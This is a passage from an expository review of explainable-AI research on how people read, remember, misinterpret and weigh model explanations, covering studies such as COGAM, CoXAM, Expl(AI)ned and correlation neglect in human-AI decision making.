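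The researchers had spotted from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. But they were looking for faults, while the participants were paid a flat fee to price apartments.

### Longer rules and new concepts

The apartment experiments compare only two sizes of model. Two related studies varied the length of an explanation in finer steps, using decision sets (lists of if-then rules). In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) gave people facts about an imaginary alien, a set of rules and a suggested output, and asked whether the output was consistent with the rules. They varied the number of lines and the number of terms in a line's output.

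They also varied how many new concepts the rules introduced. In one line, the alien might count as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing, and later lines would use "windy" as a condition. The definition makes those later lines shorter, but the reader has to learn it. The researchers call it a cognitive chunk, although it isn't yet a chunk in the psychologist's sense because readers don't already know it.

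In general, more complex rules made people slower and less satisfied. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to other tasks, including simulation, and found that new concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues summarise this group's research as finding that the number of chunks and the size of the model both affect how well people can simulate it.

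The difference between new concepts and repeated terms is consistent with how working memory operates. A repeated term gives the reader only one more line to check, but a new concept such as "windy" requires her to find its definition, work out whether it applies and remember the answer while she reads the line that uses it. Word count doesn't measure this difference, because a text with a new concept can be shorter than one without it.

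Slowness and error are different problems. An extra twenty seconds hardly matters to an engineer who must check a rule before approving a loan system, but it may lead someone who is free to skip the explanation to stop reading.

### Counting the bends in a chart

Many explanations are charts, and their difficulty depends on shape as well as size. A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts by adding up one curve per feature:

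$$\hat y=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

The apartment regression is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM with other curves could add a lot to the predicted price for the second bathroom and almost nothing for the third, which would reduce the error on the three-bathroom apartment. But the reader would have to remember a curve instead of a single number.

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) present *COGAM*, a method that automatically balances a model's accuracy against the load its charts place on a reader. They estimate load by counting visual chunks, the pieces of a chart that a reader has to take in separately. A wiggly curve has more chunks than a straight line. COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, looks for an accurate model with few chunks and produces a hybrid in which some features get a single coefficient and others get a curve with fewer bends. Abdul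 and colleagues report that the hybrid is more accurate than a sparse linear model (one that uses only a few coefficients), and about as accurate as a full generalized additive model (GAM) with less load.

According to *Human-centred explainable AI*, an account by their own university (NUS Computing), the researchers first calibrated the chunk counts against the time people took to read the charts. They then compared COGAM with sparse linear models and full GAMs in a controlled user study, testing whether people could read the explanations, remember them and apply them to new cases. They found that COGAM reduced cognitive load. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, study a simpler measure, the number of kinks in a curve, which are the points where it switches between rising and falling.

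Counting the bends in a curve doesn't show which ones can be safely removed. Suppose a hospital model's risk curve dips oddly for patients in their eighties. If the dip affects few patients, removing it barely reduces accuracy and makes the curve easier to read. But the dip might have been the only visible sign that the model had learned something false from its data. Removing it does no harm if the hospital uses the simplified model, because the false pattern is gone. If the hospital keeps using the original model but shows doctors the simplified chart, the false pattern still affects the predictions and doctors can no longer see it.

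### Teaching an explanation in stages

COGAM improves a single explanation, but people can also build up knowledge over several. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) compares this to learning Newton's mechanics before relativity. Its method explains a complicated model's house prices with base coefficients for typical houses, then adds corrections for unusual ones. For instance, each bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of most houses. For the minority of larger houses, the explanation adds another $51,000 per bathroom, for a total of $68,000.

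The method divides the houses into groups using simple rules, such as whether the living area exceeds a threshold. It fits base coefficients to the largest group, then fits corrections for the other groups, setting as many of them as possible to zero. A reader who knows the base coefficients then has only a few new numbers to learn.

Suppose an explanation uses four features and divides houses into two groups. Separate explanations for each group need eight coefficients in total, but if only the value of a bathroom differs between the groups, the incremental version needs five. A single explanation for all houses needs four but is less faithful. Local explanations such as LIME's, one for each house, can be more faithful than any of these, but someone using 1,000 of them to understand the whole model would face 4,000 coefficients.

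Bo and colleagues counted coefficients to rate the incremental version as more memorable than separate explanations and equally faithful. But people may not find five numbers in two layers easier than eight in two plain lists, particularly if they forget which houses the correction applies to.

Staged explanations could also alert readers to unusual cases, much as the red warning did in the apartment experiment, because a correction appears only for those cases. This would work only if the method had put the case in a separate group. The three-bathroom apartment was odd because of its combination of bathrooms and bedrooms, so the method would have to split on bathrooms and then on bedrooms, and it might not make those splits for so rare a layout.

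### Simulated readers

Testing every possible length and format of explanation on people is expensive. The group at the National University of Singapore that developed COGAM and Incremental XAI has also built computer models of the people who read explanations, which simulate forgetting, noisy judgements and mental shortcuts.

The version in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is called CoXAM and takes two kinds of explanation as input. Weights are coefficients to multiply and add, as in the apartment model. Rules form a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is alcohol above 11?" The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while using such explanations and identified seven reasoning strategies. With weights, some students did rough sums, while others ignored the numbers and considered only which attributes looked high and whether each one raised or lowered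 the prediction. With rules, students followed the branches.

CoXAM has three main parts. The first is memory. Each fact from the explanation has an activation, which depends on how often and how recently the reader has used it:

$$A=\ln\Bigl(\sum_j \Delta t_j^{-0.5}\Bigr)-m+\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta t_j$ is the time since the $j$th use, $m$ counts mismatches with what the reader is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. She recalls the fact if its activation exceeds a threshold. Without noise, a coefficient she used 10 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of about −0.9, which falls to −2.2 five minutes later. With a threshold of −1.5, she would recall the coefficient at first but not after those five minutes.

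The second part turns evidence into an answer. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

$$e=\frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight for attribute $r$ and $x_r$ is its value. If three attributes contribute +3, +1 and −2, the total is 2 out of a possible 6, so $e$ is one third. The reader then accumulates this evidence with random errors until she is sure enough to answer. With effort $a$ and noise $\nu$, she gives the answer that the evidence favours with probability

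$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2ae/\nu^2)}$$

If $a$ and $\nu$ are both 1, the probability is 66%. Doubling her effort raises it to 79%, but she takes about 3.6 times as long to decide, according to CoXAM's formula.

The third part chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time it takes, so it may not choose the most accurate one. CoXAM counts one second for reading an item and two for a mental calculation. When it was given a mixture of weights and rules for the wine data, it favored the rules because they took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1, although using the weights was slightly more accurate.

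The researchers then tested 340 people recruited online. Participants guessed how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check that the researchers describe as straightforward, so the results leave out nearly half of those who tried. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The explanations agreed with the AI system on 90% of cases, so someone who applied them perfectly could have scored about 90%.

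With rules on the screen, people were right 78.7% of the time about mushrooms and 74.8% about wine. When they had to remember the rules, they scored 63.9% on both. People given weights did about equally well whether or not the weights were on the screen. The researchers infer that weights are easier to internalise. This is convincing for wine, since people recalling weights scored 72.3%. For mushrooms, people scored only 65.6% even with the weights on the screen, so they may have done equally well from memory because the weights had helped them little when visible.

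CoXAM offers a reason why rules are hard to remember. To follow a three-level tree from memory, a reader has to recall ten facts: an attribute, a threshold and a branch at each level, and then the final label. If she has a 95% chance of recalling each one, she recalls all ten only 60% of the time. A reader who forgets one of six weights can often still reach the right answer using the others.

The length of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy in this experiment. Some participants saw two-level trees or three weights, and others saw three-level trees or six weights. That contrasts with the apartment experiments, where eight coefficients were much harder than two. The range here was smaller, and people only had to choose between two categories, which often takes no more than a rough impression.

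People did worse on counterfactual questions, in which they had to change one attribute to change the AI system's answer. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. CoXAM estimates that people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials.

### How well the simulations match people

CoXAM closely reproduces the average accuracy of different groups. Across 12 combinations of data, format and testing condition, its scores correlated with people's at 0.91 and were typically off by 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual questions, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. However, the researchers tuned CoXAM to each participant's answers before comparing the averages, so these figures measure how well it describes people whose answers were used to tune it, which is easier than predicting how new people would respond to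 a new explanation.

CoXAM is much less precise about individuals. Based on the fit statistics that Bin Rawshan and colleagues report, it gave people's actual answers a probability of around 60% on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It fitted people given rules slightly better than people given weights.

The researchers also compared CoXAM with a simulated reader who applies the explanation correctly apart from random slips, which is close to perfect internalisation. For mushroom rules, this reader matched people's responses almost as well as CoXAM did, and better after a penalty for CoXAM's extra adjustable settings. For mushroom weights, it matched them less well than a coin toss would. People can evidently read a small tree more or less as its designers intend, but they use a list of weights in some other way.

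A companion model, *CoAX*, covers feature scores. It simulates readers who compare a case with similar ones they remember, or add up the scores. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 335 people on three data sets. One group saw feature attributions, another saw feature importance, which keeps only the scores that support the prediction, and a third saw no explanation.

All the participants who saw attributions and weren't apparently guessing fitted the same strategy of adding up the scores. With importance scores, 22% to 35% fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation, and a few treated the pattern of scores as if it were the data. Importance scores contain less information than attributions, but they don't reduce the reader's work, because readers have to work out the direction of each effect themselves.

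CoAX matched group accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.988, and assigned higher probabilities to people's answers than standard machine learning models did. For attributions, however, two of those models scored better than CoAX after a penalty for the number of settings, so its more elaborate psychology adds little when everyone simply adds up the bars.

The researchers used CoAX to simulate results on the wine data with one to nine attributes. As attributes were added, accuracy fell without explanations but rose with attributions. This is a hypothesis to test on people, but it suggests why eight numbers could be manageable in one format and too much in another. A reader of attributions only has to add, whereas a reader of the apartment coefficients has to multiply eight times first.

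### What a shorter explanation costs

In the apartment experiments, the short explanation of the two-feature model was also complete, because the model used only those two features. Usually the model is complicated and someone writes a shorter account of it. A shorter account is easier to absorb but leaves out more of the model, so even a reader who applies it perfectly will sometimes be wrong about what the model does.

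A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers, an explanation agrees with it in a fraction $F$ of cases, and a reader applies the explanation correctly in a fraction $A$. If her slips are unrelated to the explanation's errors, she predicts the model correctly with probability

$$P=FA+(1-F)(1-A)$$

The second term covers cases where the reader's mistake cancels the explanation's error. In the mushroom experiment, $F$ was 0.9, so a score of 78.7% means people applied the rules correctly about 86% of the time, and a score of 65.6% means they applied the weights correctly about 70% of the time. In both cases, people made errors more often than the explanation did, which was wrong 10% of the time.

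A short explanation might agree with the model in 80% of cases and a long one in 95%. If people apply the short one correctly 95% of the time and the long one 75% of the time, their answers match the model 77% of the time with the short one and 72.5% with the long one. If practice raises their accuracy in applying the long one to 85%, they match the model 81.5% of the time, and the long one becomes the better choice. The best length therefore depends on the reader, and someone who uses the same tool every week can benefit from a longer explanation than someone who sees it once.

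The calculation treats all of the model's answers as equally important, but people often read explanations to learn about the exceptions. A short account is likely to omit rare cases first, because leaving them out reduces accuracy the least. The counterfactual questions also show that an omission can matter more for one purpose than for another. The wine rules predicted most of the AI system's answers, but their thresholds differed slightly from the system's. Someone who read the tree correctly and moved the alcohol level just past the tree's threshold could find that the system's answer stayed the same.

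One way around the trade-off is to hide a model's internals until the user asks for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this, along with getting people to make their own estimate first and training a second model to flag unusual cases. Their third and fourth experiments support the last two ideas, but they didn't test hiding the internals. Hiding them would remove the distraction, but a person pricing the three-bathroom apartment would have to suspect something was wrong before she asked to see the coefficients.

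## What people wrongly infer from correct explanations

A reader can take in every number in a correct explanation and still come to a false conclusion, because she may use the explanation to answer a question it doesn't address. Shortening the explanation doesn't prevent this, since a shorter one leaves more for her to infer.

### What an importance score leaves out

Suppose a model predicts diabetes risk using three coefficients on comparable scales: +1.2 for glucose, +0.6 for body mass index and −0.2 for insulin. A feature importance chart commonly ignores the signs and shows each coefficient as a share of the total, here 60%, 30% and 10%. A reader may conclude that higher insulin raises the predicted risk, when in this model it lowers the risk. Studying the chart harder wouldn't help, because a model with +0.2 for insulin would produce the same chart.

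Feature attributions for one person do have a sign, but people misread that too. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is

$$\phi=w\,(x-\bar x)$$

where $w$ is the coefficient, $x$ is this person's value and $\bar x$ is the average value. Suppose the number of loans contributes −20 points to an applicant's credit score. The coefficient might be +10 and she might have two loans fewer than average, in which case another loan would raise her score. Or the coefficient might be −10 and she might have two more than average, in which case another loan would lower it. The −20 is correct either way, and it doesn't tell her which case she is in.

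Even a reader who gets the direction right can wrongly treat the model as a description of causes. A model might correctly learn that people who take blood pressure tablets have more heart attacks, because doctors prescribe the tablets to people at risk. A patient who stopped taking them would lower her predicted risk but probably raise her actual risk. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, describe a similar mistake, in which a patient sees that cholesterol contributed most to her predicted risk of a heart attack and wrongly concludes that lowering her cholesterol would be enough. The effect of cholesterol may depend on her blood pressure and exercise.

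### Testing what people read into explanations

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people make such inferences. The 200 participants, all in the UK and most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was faithful.

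Each participant saw four formats: the model itself (as an equation or a decision tree), a feature importance chart, a decision surface and a counterfactual. The decision surface showed how the prediction for one person would change as two of her measurements varied, and the counterfactual described the smallest change that would alter her prediction. For each format, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, only one of which could be judged from the explanation. For the decision surface, the statement that could not be judged was that the two measurements shown were the most influential of all seven. The researchers had picked those two at random from the ones the model used.

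| Format | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the paper's regression coefficients. Random answers would have been right a third of the time, so for three of the formats people did worse than chance at recognising that they couldn't tell. People who understood more of the settled statements were no better at this.

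Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most over-interpret the formats they understand best. The two best-understood formats had the lowest scores on open statements, but neither score was significantly lower than the one for the model itself, which people understood worst. Only counterfactuals clearly stand out. The pattern may also arise because someone confused by a format might answer "cannot infer" to everything, and so get the settled statement wrong and the open one right.

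Test-taking habits probably lowered the scores as well, since people tend to assume that a quiz question has an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for only about 28% of the statements where it was correct, and for about 19% of those where it was wrong. But these habits can't fully explain the scores. People who were merely guessing should have been less confident, yet those who over-interpreted the importance chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits.

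In a later interview study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked nine people without training in machine learning to interpret explanations of an applicant's score for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation contained the answer to a question, participants usually found it. When it didn't, they rarely said so, and instead assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that.

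One format was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. All nine participants assumed that the shape of a curve showed how important the feature was to the applicant's current score. The formula above shows why this is wrong. If an applicant's payment record is average, $x-\bar x$ is zero and the record contributes nothing to the gap between her score and the average, however steep the curve is. Seven of the nine also assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

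### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their own understanding of something lower once they had to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of AI models produce this illusion.

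Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of how likely each borrower was to default. Colours showed the SHAP value of each feature, and people could load new requests or invent their own. They wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict in other cases. Then they found out how they had done. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it online on their own. The online group also had a first stage in which they saw only predictions.

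| Average rating after | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

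The fall in ratings after people saw their results isn't very strong evidence of an illusion, because anyone who gets three questions out of eight right has good reason to lower her rating. The earlier fall in the moderated group is better evidence, because nobody had yet told them how they had done. They spent about 11 minutes writing explanations and became less sure of themselves. The online group spent about seven minutes and hardly changed their ratings, so writing an explanation may help only people who put some effort into it.

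It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence the explanations caused. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and exploring them raised that rating by only 0.42. Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without seeing explanations, so we can't compare the gain in confidence with the gain in knowledge.

Comments from six of the moderated participants, who thought aloud, suggest how the false beliefs formed. They understood individual loan requests but struggled to tell which patterns held generally. Some remembered rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" without noticing that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Each SHAP value described one request, and they had built a rule for all requests from a few of these values. Convincing text from language models can mislead people in a related way. *Evaluating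 the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that users who were more persuaded by explanations got worse at spotting wrong answers.

### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

A misreading does more damage if the reader carries it into later decisions. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested whether this happens by measuring how people made decisions before, during and after they had access to explanations.

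In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Each investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them to a borrower, getting back 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already made their choice, and investors saw ten of each borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Everyone made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Half the participants also saw LIME scores for each trait. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without help.

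| Share of decisions that earned the most | Before | With help | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions significantly worse, both while the explanations were on the screen and afterwards. Most of the harm involved very competitive borrowers. The LIME scores correctly showed that competitiveness counted against repayment in the model. But the model had already taken that into account and still predicted that many of these borrowers would repay. People who saw the explanations overruled such predictions 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. For other borrowers, the two groups overruled the model about equally often.

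Participants had suspected competitive borrowers from the start, and the explanations strengthened that suspicion. Explanations that contradicted people's beliefs had less lasting effect. At first, participants relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, a trait to which the model gave almost no weight. They relied on agreeableness about 45% less while the explanations showed this, but returned to their old habit once they no longer saw the explanations.

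The second study involved 153 professionals from the German real estate industry, who estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. Before and after this task, they also said how much they thought the city, a balcony and the local share of Green Party voters each raised or lowered the price. During the task, some of them saw a model's predictions, some saw predictions with SHAP values, and the rest had no help.

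Experts without help changed their beliefs about each attribute by €166 on average. Those who saw predictions changed them by €165, so predictions alone apparently had no effect on their beliefs. Those who also saw SHAP values changed them by €299, in the direction of those values. This change is useful if the model has found a pattern that the experts had missed. The model had learned from thousands of actual listings, so the experts had decent reason to learn from it in Frankfurt and Cologne.

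However, the experts learned selectively. When they held a belief confidently, an explanation influenced them about three times as much if it agreed with the direction of that belief as it did otherwise. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give the explanation the same weight either way. That standard seems too strict, because an expert who is sure that balconies raise prices could reasonably take a negative score for a balcony as a sign that the model is faulty, and trust it less.

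The experts also applied what they had learned to another city. Each of them priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, without any help. Those who had seen explanations gave an average price of €6,092 if the district had many Green voters and €3,140 if it had few. That gap of about €2,950 was more than twice the gap of about €1,265 that the SHAP values had shown for Frankfurt and Cologne. Among experts who had received no help earlier, the gap was only about €480.

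Nothing in the explanations supported this inference about Chemnitz, but we can't say that it made the experts' estimates less accurate. The groups didn't differ significantly in how close their estimates came to actual prices. Each expert priced only one apartment in Chemnitz, so the averages are rough.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

A reader can also form a false belief by perfectly understanding a false explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, isolated this harm by pairing incorrect explanations with correct advice. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. A quarter had no help, and the rest saw the right answer from a language model. Some of these people also saw a correct explanation, and others saw an incorrect one that justified the answer with features of a different style.

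Participants classified 12 buildings this way and then six more on their own. They also described each style in writing, and a language model graded the descriptions.

| Group (40 people each) | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
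| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues write that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task themselves, but their results support this only weakly. People given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate during the task than people given correct ones, apparently because some rejected right answers that came with bad reasons. Afterwards, though, they classified buildings about as well as people who had seen only answers. They scored nine points lower than the correct-explanation group, but that gap could have been chance (p = 0.085). Their descriptions of the styles were significantly worse than those of the answer-only group, which suggests they had absorbed some false information about architecture.

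A better explanation would fix this kind of harm. But in the investment game, the explanation was roughly right about the model, and people still did significantly worse with it than with the prediction alone. LIME only approximates a model, so its errors may have contributed a little, but more faithful scores wouldn't have stopped investors from overruling a prediction because of one bad trait that the model had already taken into account.

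### Stating what an explanation doesn't show

Xuan and colleagues (2025) doubt that adding a disclaimer is enough to prevent over-interpretation. A doctor looking at an explanation for one patient might, for instance, see a disclaimer that glucose isn't necessarily the most important factor for other patients. But an explanation leaves so much unstated that a full list of its limits would overwhelm people, and they would still have to understand and apply it. The researchers suggest adding a second explanation that answers the question people are likely to get wrong, such as showing feature attributions next to a counterfactual.

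The nine interviews in *Explanation Navigator* suggest that a second explanation doesn't reliably help either. When participants saw all three formats together, they tended to pick a favourite and interpret the others as agreeing with it. One participant inferred from the curves which features were most important, found that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that she could read importance from the curves. A chatbot that answered questions by showing the appropriate explanation didn't fix the problem, because it never told people what was wrong with their inference.

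The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells a user when the explanation on her screen can't answer her question, says why, and shows her one that can. The design follows research on refutation texts, which correct a misconception by stating it, explaining why it is wrong and offering an alternative.

They tested the chatbot with 316 people online. One group saw only an explanation with a short note about its purpose. Another used a version of the chatbot that stated limits but showed no second explanation, and a third used the full version. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". About half the participants worked with feature attributions and the rest with curves.

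| Group | Attributions: answerable questions | Attributions: unanswerable questions | Attributions: all | Curves: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | about 37% | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot states limits | 79.2% | about 50% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot also adds an explanation | 80.4% | about 73% | 76.0% | 72.0% |

(For attributions, the figures for unanswerable questions follow from the other two columns.) Stating limits helped, and adding a second explanation helped considerably more. Answering "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, so the overall scores for the version that only stated limits are less impressive than they look. But people who worked with attributions also did better on answerable questions, so they weren't simply becoming more sceptical of everything.

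This is the most direct test of a remedy for over-interpretation among these studies, though it favoured the chatbot in some ways. The researchers had programmed the chatbot with the common misreadings from their interviews, and the test asked about many of the same ones. Participants had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants, which ordinary users might not do. They spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people without the chatbot, so extra practice may explain some of their advantage. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took almost the same time. The test came straight after the training and measured whether people could recognise the limits of an explanation, so it doesn't show whether they would make better decisions.

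Another possible remedy is to test readers on what they think they know. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant said he would understand the model much better if he could do the task again, but the study had no second round to test this.

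## How people weigh a model's information against their own

People who understand an explanation still have to decide how far it should change their minds. They usually have evidence of their own, as a doctor does after looking at an X-ray or a buyer does after walking around an apartment. How far they should change their minds depends on how good the model's evidence is and how much of it they already have.

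### Counting a fact twice

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. You multiply the odds before seeing any evidence by the likelihood ratio of each new fact, which is how many times more common the fact is when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose a loan applicant is equally likely to repay or default, so the odds are 1 to 1, and steady jobs are three times as common among people who repay as among people who default. A loan officer who learns that the applicant has a steady job should put the odds of repayment at 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

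Now a model that used only the applicant's job also gives a 75% chance of repayment. The officer has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 75%. If she treats the model's estimate as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by three again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. That would be correct if the model had used an independent fact that also favoured repayment 3 to 1. Both estimates are 75% in either case, so she can't combine them correctly without knowing what the model's estimate is based on.

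The error can be much larger when the conclusion starts out unlikely. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI system were only repeating the doctor's evidence, the second flag would leave the probability at 6.5%.

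Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by asking people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one task, four computers produced equally reliable estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. One group saw these numbers. A second group saw the first number, followed by its average with each of the other three: 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, and they had passed a quiz on how the averages worked. Anyone who averaged the four messages would get 9.88, because all four include the 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, and the groups differed in the same way in nine tasks out of ten. Most people in the second group either corrected for the overlap fully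 or ignored it almost completely.

Tripling the pay made people think for longer but didn't reduce double counting. The mistake almost disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, and most people answered correctly when they worked with both kinds of message and could see how they differed. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people mainly struggle to notice the overlap and think it through, since most can do the arithmetic. The result with two computers is mildly encouraging for someone who consults one model, because she also has only two sources to combine. But the participants knew exactly how their sources overlapped, and users of a model rarely do.

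### When a person and a model do worse together

*A Bayesian Framework* works out how much damage double counting does. The truth is an unknown number, and the person and the AI each have a noisy estimate of it. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. Call the precision of what everyone knows beforehand $\tau_0$, that of the person's evidence $\tau_H$ and that of the AI's evidence $\tau_A$. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If we measure loss by the average squared error, then the person alone and the AI alone lose

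$$L_H=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H},\qquad L_{AI}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}$$

An ideal person would allow for the overlap and could never do worse with the AI than without it. The framework compares her with someone who knows how precise both sources are but treats them as independent. With the AI's help, that person loses

$$L_{both}=\frac{1}{S}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the three precisions. Her loss would be $1/S$ if the sources were independent, and the overlap multiplies that loss by the factor in brackets. The table gives the losses when $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1 and she already has 60% of the AI's evidence.

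| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Both, double counting | Both, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With the weakest AI, the person who double counts would do better alone. With the middle one, she and the AI together beat either of them separately. With the strongest, she should leave the decision to the AI. In general, the AI helps her only if

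$$\tau_A>(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps. In this example, if the overlap is above three quarters, the pair cannot beat both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is.

The harm is fairly small, though. It follows from the model's formulas that double counting can waste the AI's help, but can never push the person's loss more than one eighth above what it would be without the AI.

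Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend this approach to yes-or-no questions and allow for people who trust the AI too little or too much. They measure evidence in log-odds, which can be added instead of multiplied. A person who ignores the overlap decides according to the sign of

$$\ell_H+\beta\,\ell_A$$

where $\ell_H$ is her own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the AI's, and $\beta$ is her trust, with 1 meaning that she takes the AI's evidence at face value. They prove that a weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone whenever

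$$\lambda>1-\frac{\beta}{2}$$

Under the same condition, improving a weak AI can lower a person's accuracy further, because she counts more evidence twice. Suppose she is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its evidence. By the paper's formula, as the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, her accuracy with its help falls from 76% to 75%. It returns to 76% only when the AI's accuracy reaches about 74%. Trusting the AI less reduces this risk. If she gives it a quarter of the proper weight, a weak AI can lower her accuracy only when she already has more than 87.5% of its evidence.

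Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, a data set of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then after seeing a response from one of two models that are now old, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Among the 315 workers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85%, less than the 88% GPT-4o scored alone, and workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

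The main problem was that workers gave the AI too little weight, a little over a quarter of what an ideal user would give it. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to be above 86% for a weak AI to do harm, but it was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. These data therefore can't show whether a stronger AI ever makes people less accurate. Kong and colleagues also reject the idea that workers ignored the overlap completely, although they can't say how much of it workers noticed.

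The estimate of trust may be somewhat unfair to the workers. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but a worker who saw one response couldn't have known that rate. The researchers also simulated a rule that settled disagreements using this rate and the worker's stated confidence. The rule beat the real workers by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than them with Llama. The researchers suggest the workers did better with Llama because they could read and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't do.

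### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Double counting seems to matter more in radiology, where the doctor and the AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed past cases from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's probability for each condition. The system dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an assessment as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

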